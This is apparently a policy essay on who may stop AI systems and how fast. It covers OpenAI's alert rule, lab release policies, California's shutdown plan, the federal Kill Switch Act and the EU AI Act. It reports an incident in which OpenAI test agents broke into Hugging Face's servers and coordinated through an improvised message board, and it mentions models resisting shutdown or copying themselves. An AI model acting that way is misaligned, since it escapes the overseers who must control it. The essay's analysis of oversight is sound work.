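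Governments don't always obey written limits on emergency powers, either. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115 (13%) unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters, perhaps because people disagree more about whether a protest is an emergency than about whether a flood is. Among emergencies that began with domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution listed more reasons for declaring one, which may be because a longer list gives a leader more to reinterpret.

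### Which emergencies get an inquiry

Official inquiries are a biased sample for comparing committees with individuals because they start after something has gone badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committees handle 100 emergencies and lone officials handle 20, and that both fail one time in ten. Investigators who examine every failure will write ten reports about committees and two about individuals. Although the two are equally reliable, a reader who counts the reports will conclude that committees are five times as dangerous.

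Committees also leave more evidence of their mistakes. We know about the confusion and the press release because American law required the NRC's commissioners to record their closed meetings. If Hendrie had run the agency alone, he might have been just as confused for just as long, but he would have kept much of that confusion to himself. Similarly, we know about the remark about everybody leaving the room because the FAA recorded its phone lines.

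Inquiries may also explain failures by committees and by individuals differently. Investigators tend to look for a flaw in the structure when a committee fails, as the Kemeny Commission did, but when one person fails they can blame bad judgement and recommend replacing that person, which leaves the arrangement intact. Stories about successful individuals are also biased. Petrov and Sliney became famous for being right, while an officer who made an equally bold decision and was wrong would probably be cited as a warning against exceeding one's authority.

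The figures from Hart and Goldwater are unusual because they include the thousands of calls in which nothing went wrong. Without such figures, nobody could tell whether the calls of 1979 and 1980 were typical. But the senators investigated only because the system's false alarms had frightened people.

A fairer sample would include every alarm, whether or not it led to harm. Hospitals, power companies and air traffic control centres already record many minor emergencies, and researchers could compare those that a group handled with those that one person handled. They would have to adjust for difficulty, because organisations often send the harder cases to a committee, which would make the committee look worse than it is.

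### What separated the fast groups from the slow ones

The number of people who had to agree doesn't explain the differences in speed.

| Decision | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Land all aircraft, 2001 | One manager | Under 5 minutes after the Pentagon crash |
| Request fighters for United 93, 2001 | Officials at FAA headquarters | No request in 29 minutes |
| Dismiss the missile alarm, 1979 | Officers at several command posts | About 6 minutes |
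| Declare COVID-19 an emergency, 2020 | One official, after hearing a committee | 8 days from the first meeting |
| Declare mpox an emergency, 2022 | One official, after hearing a committee | 30 days from the first meeting |
| Protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, 2023 | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary | A little over 2 days |

These decisions differ too much for a strict comparison, since recognising a faulty screen is easier than judging how far a virus will spread. Still, the officers in 1979 and the financial authorities in 2023 had some advantages that the slow groups lacked.

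The people handling the bank rescue and the missile officers knew who had to take part, because the law named the bodies that could approve the rescue and the officers had a permanent line to one another. On 11 September, the hijack protocol also named the people to ask, but it assumed that there would be time to ask them and that the hijackers wouldn't try to hide the plane. When those assumptions failed, nobody at headquarters seems to have known who should make the request.

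They also had evidence they could check. The missile officers asked the radar stations what they had seen, and the bank's withdrawals were recorded. The NRC's commissioners relied on fragments of information that had passed through several people, and they did better once Denton reported to everyone from the plant. But in the Bosnian case the commanders knew that Serb forces were advancing, and the dual key still delayed the planes, because good information speeds up a group only when its members want roughly the same thing.

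A visible deadline helped the bank's rescuers, and the approach of supposed missiles must have helped the officers focus. The supervisors in 2022 and the WHO's committee had no fixed moment after which waiting would clearly be worse. A deadline works less well if the people who must meet it can't see it. At 9:46 the command centre told headquarters that United 93 was 29 minutes from Washington, but no decision followed.

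Finally, practice seems to matter at least as much as authority. Sliney had no precedent for his order, but air traffic controllers land aircraft every day, so they could carry it out without instructions. The FAA and the military had no comparable routine for working together on a hijacking, because they had last done so in 1993. The retailer's committee may need four hours to convene partly because it rarely meets. If the five overseers joined a short call about every unexplained alert, with the agent's log open in front of them, most of the calls would turn out to be about nothing, as nearly all of the missile officers' calls did.

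## Rules for stopping AI systems: who may act, and how soon

Calls like those work only if everyone on the line knows who may stop the system. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to settle who may stop its own experiments. Lawmakers in Washington and officials in California proposed letting the government stop a system when its maker doesn't.

### Half an hour to clear an alert

OpenAI is expanding its use of software that checks its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around a safeguard. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people who answer are allowed to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

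The new rule makes halting the default, so staff would need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, the staff on call looked for a reason to stop the test and advised that they had none. If everyone meets both targets, a test pauses about an hour after the software spots a problem. The retailer's agent would make 180 changes in that time. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped test.

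OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a page helps only if somebody then stops the test, and staff could still fail to act on an accurate alert, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI is therefore working out which behaviours staff must always escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, such as the message board these agents improvised.

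The rule doesn't make clear how many of the three teams must be satisfied that an alert is false. Suppose each team, judging independently, would wrongly dismiss one real alert in five. Together they would dismiss less than 1% of real alerts if all three had to agree, but 49% if any one team could dismiss an alert alone. The research team may be the easiest to satisfy, because it wants the results of its experiment.

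When three teams share a duty, each may also wait for the others to act. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would make diffusion of responsibility much less dangerous, because the agent would stop if nobody responded. An automatic stop suits internal tests better than services that hospitals rely on, which would first need a tested fallback.

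Larger decisions, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, go through a slower process. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company's practices. The advisory group can't block a decision, just as the WHO's experts can't block the Director-General. Unlike those experts, its members work for the people they advise, which Madison would have considered a poor basis for independence.

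OpenAI has also promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. Whoever approves a restart should first have to read what the staff on call found, because in July the leaders didn't know about the message board.

### Release decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published policies that mostly concern slower decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Either of them could block a release, because the model stayed unreleased if they disagreed.

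That policy also committed Anthropic to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. A pause now depends partly on what the company's leaders think their rivals are doing, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous skills such as helping with cyberattacks. The company may release a model that reaches one of these levels only after an internal governance body has accepted the safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If that body can't agree, the model stays off the market. The 2025 version extends such reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company, which matters because OpenAI's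 agents did their damage before any release.

These two policies name the people or bodies that must approve a release, which guards against one careless executive. But all of these approvers work for the company, as OpenAI's advisers do. The policies also do little about a fault that emerges and does harm overnight.

### California's emergency order

A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours. The state has no power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

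In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend changes, including a "kill switch" for emergencies. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts.

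A California proposal would let state officials order a model to stop if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would stay in force during court review, though the developer could seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

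The company would still have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company couldn't or wouldn't contain a grave danger, according to *California moves to seize the AI off switch from the companies*, a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Companies would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The agencies admit that it is hard to disable a model that already runs on outside servers.

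One body could therefore stop a system without any other official having a veto, and a court could review the stop afterwards. The rules for ending the order are weaker, because the officials who declared the danger would also judge whether it had passed. Ackerman would probably want the order to lapse on a fixed date unless somebody else voted to extend it.

The agencies would also shorten the reporting deadline for most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and keep a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). For OpenAI, the effect would have depended on which alert the deadline was counted from. If it was the alert of 19 July, a report would have been due on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and the same day OpenAI announced it publicly. If it was the alert of 27 June, the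 report would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Under the 15-day rule, counting from that earlier alert, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July, a day after those commands.

The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters at least as much as the deadline, and the agencies want to widen it. Even under a wider definition, OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise on 27 June that they had something to report, and the state would have needed people who understood the report.

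### Critics of the California power

In October, Anthropic suggested a different arrangement, in which California could ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A judge would check the evidence before the stop instead of after it. This would protect companies from a hasty or vindictive official, but it would give the judge a veto. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, about 3,900 more actions would have taken place if a judge had needed one day to decide. For a release planned weeks ahead, a day in court would matter very little.

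When the agencies published their plan, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed its progress on issues such as independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics could use the same argument against his plan, because the new shutdown power would also mainly concern major developers.

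The auditors whose findings would inform an order may also lack independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies to get more work. An auditor in that position may keep quiet about a doubt. The agencies suggest that the state could consider assigning auditors to companies, and could revoke the licences of auditors that don't stay independent.

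For now, the plan has no legal force, and the legislature can't act on it quickly. All pending bills lapsed when its two-year session ended on 30 November 2026. The new legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then recess until 4 January, the legislative expert Chris Micheli told KALW (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Newsom planned an order that would let agencies begin preparing for new AI laws before they pass, according to CalMatters (*Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on 4 January and has promised "real shutdown authority".

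By then, almost six months will have passed since the attack. Such a delay is normal for a new law and gives critics time to find faults in the plan, but companies keep testing and releasing models in the meantime.

### A federal switch held by one official

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent.

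Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would justify an order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The measures would have to fit the danger, so officials might first tell a company to reduce the system's computing power or disable one of its abilities. The company would carry out the order on its own computers and confirm that it had done so, which officials could then check through audits and inspections.

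The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered the event that prompted it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which California's agencies consider too long.

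The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and could hardly afford to refuse. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine while keeping the system running, so the fine alone might not make the largest companies obey.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government would be "very unlikely" to use the power in time to stop a cyberattack. The events of July support him, since an official who relies on the company for warning can't act before the company notices. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. Any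 minimum standard carries that last risk, but it could still require more than the weakest companies do now.

Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding obligations on incident reporting and outside audits, which could block California's 48-hour rule. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, but had not yet published revised text. If Congress barred the state rules and failed to pass strong federal ones, companies would have fewer duties than if it had done nothing. Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends in January, but it remained in committee in late November.

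### A suspension under a law for something else

The federal government has already restricted AI models without such a law. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which regulate the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability. This account comes from the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. Lieu thought it embarrassing that the department had to use an export law to delay the models' public release, according to the Hungarian magazine Mandiner.

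The suspension is weak evidence of how officials would act in an emergency, because the company cooperated and the risk was foreseeable. It does show that one department can act without waiting for Congress. But export law was written to control who receives a technology, and it offers little guidance on when an AI model is safe enough to release, so a company may not know what it must fix. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether officials would treat a competitor's model the same way.

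### Europe's rule that silence means consent

The EU's AI Act gives the first decision to one national authority. If it finds that a system endangers health, safety or basic rights, it can require the company to correct the fault within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict the system or ban it in its own country. It must then inform the European Commission and the other member states.

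When one country acts against an AI system under the EU AI Act, the other member states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the measure, the other countries must also act against the system. If it rejects the measure, the first country must withdraw it.

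This avoids the deadlock that Tsebelis describes, because no other government has to agree before the first one acts. A government that ignores the notice helps confirm the stop. But the system may remain on sale in the other countries for months while their governments consider the stop. An authority could also use the procedure against a foreign competitor of a local firm, and the Commission might need half a year to overrule it.

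The Act's incident deadlines are shorter. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. However, amendments in 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

The Commission itself can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict or withdraw it. The provider must still find and stop the copies, as it would under an American order.

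### What happens when nobody decides

The table compares the rules for stopping a system that is already running.

| Rule | Who may stop the system | Who must agree first | Time allowed | If nobody acts | Who may allow a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert rule | Staff who answer the page | Nobody | 30 minutes to clear an alert | Test continues until OpenAI completes its automatic stop | OpenAI has promised to clarify |
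| California's plan | State officials | Nobody, but a court can review the order | Immediate | System keeps running | The state, or a court that suspends the order |
| Anthropic's proposal to California | A court, at the state's request | The judge | As long as the court needs | System keeps running | Probably the court |
| Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody, but must consult two officials | As soon as practicable | System keeps running | Probably the Secretary |
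| EU AI Act | One national authority, in its own country | Nobody, but others can object afterwards | Up to 15 working days for the company to correct the fault | System stays on sale | The authority, or the Commission by rejecting the measure |

Only OpenAI's rule is moving towards stopping a system when people fail to answer. The governments' rules all need an official who knows about the danger and is willing to sign an order. An official who wrongly shuts down a popular service will face angry customers the same day, while one who does nothing can say the company was responsible. Officials may therefore wait too long for the same reason as the retailer's overseers.

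A law could reduce this problem by requiring a written decision. If a company reported a loss of control, the official would have, say, six hours to either order a restriction or sign a statement that none was needed. The statement would name the person who decided. If neither document arrived in time, the company would have to pause the system.

### Misuse by one official

OpenAI's on-call staff can do little harm by abusing their power to stop a test. A state or federal official with the power to shut down a service could take it away from millions of people, or threaten to unless the company made a political concession. The official could also shut down some companies' systems and leave others running. Davidson and colleagues feared that a leader might gain sole control of the strongest AI systems, and the power to shut down rival companies' systems could help a leader do that.

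The main protections in the American proposals are the listed triggers, the duty to choose a proportionate measure, and review by the courts. An official could still exaggerate the evidence for a trigger, and a company could lose much of its business before a judge ruled. The Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes another California proposal, a ballot measure that would create a commission of seven appointed members. The commission could issue emergency orders, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

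If the commission decided by majority, and each of its seven members independently voted to stop 80% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms, it would stop 97% of the dangers and 0.3% of the false alarms. That is much better than a lone official with the same judgement would do. A corrupt member would also need to win over three colleagues. But the commission could not act until four members had read the evidence, and their votes might not be independent if one person had appointed all seven. A safer arrangement would let one official impose a restriction for two days and have the commission decide whether to extend it.

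### What drills would show

The European procedure has the longest record, because EU product law has applied similar rules to goods such as toys for years. Those cases may show how often governments object, but not how well the procedure would work on an AI system that can copy itself to another server. The suspension of Anthropic's models tested whether a company would obey, and had little to do with finding and stopping agents already out of control.

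California's agencies recommend regular tests of companies' shutdown plans. The state must first approve the independent organisations that would carry them out, and it has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The tests should include officials as well as companies, because a plan that works once an order arrives is of limited use if nobody at the state office can interpret the company's report at the weekend.

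A useful drill would start with a fault planted inside a company at a time known only to the organisers. The organisers would record when staff noticed the fault, when staff told the state, when an official decided what to do, and when the last copy of the system stopped. OpenAI took about ten days to complete that last step in July, so a drill that ended when the official signed the order would miss most of the delay. Some drills should use a harmless anomaly instead, to show how often the rules would stop a system that was working properly.

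OpenAI could test its half-hour rule more easily by sending staff unannounced test pages. It already plans automated checks of its security controls, but these don't show how staff respond to a page. If staff responded in time to all of 59 test pages, the company could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20. The tests would also need to include alerts with a plausible innocent explanation, like the one on 27 June, and OpenAI would need to count how often staff cleared such alerts because they wanted the experiment to continue.
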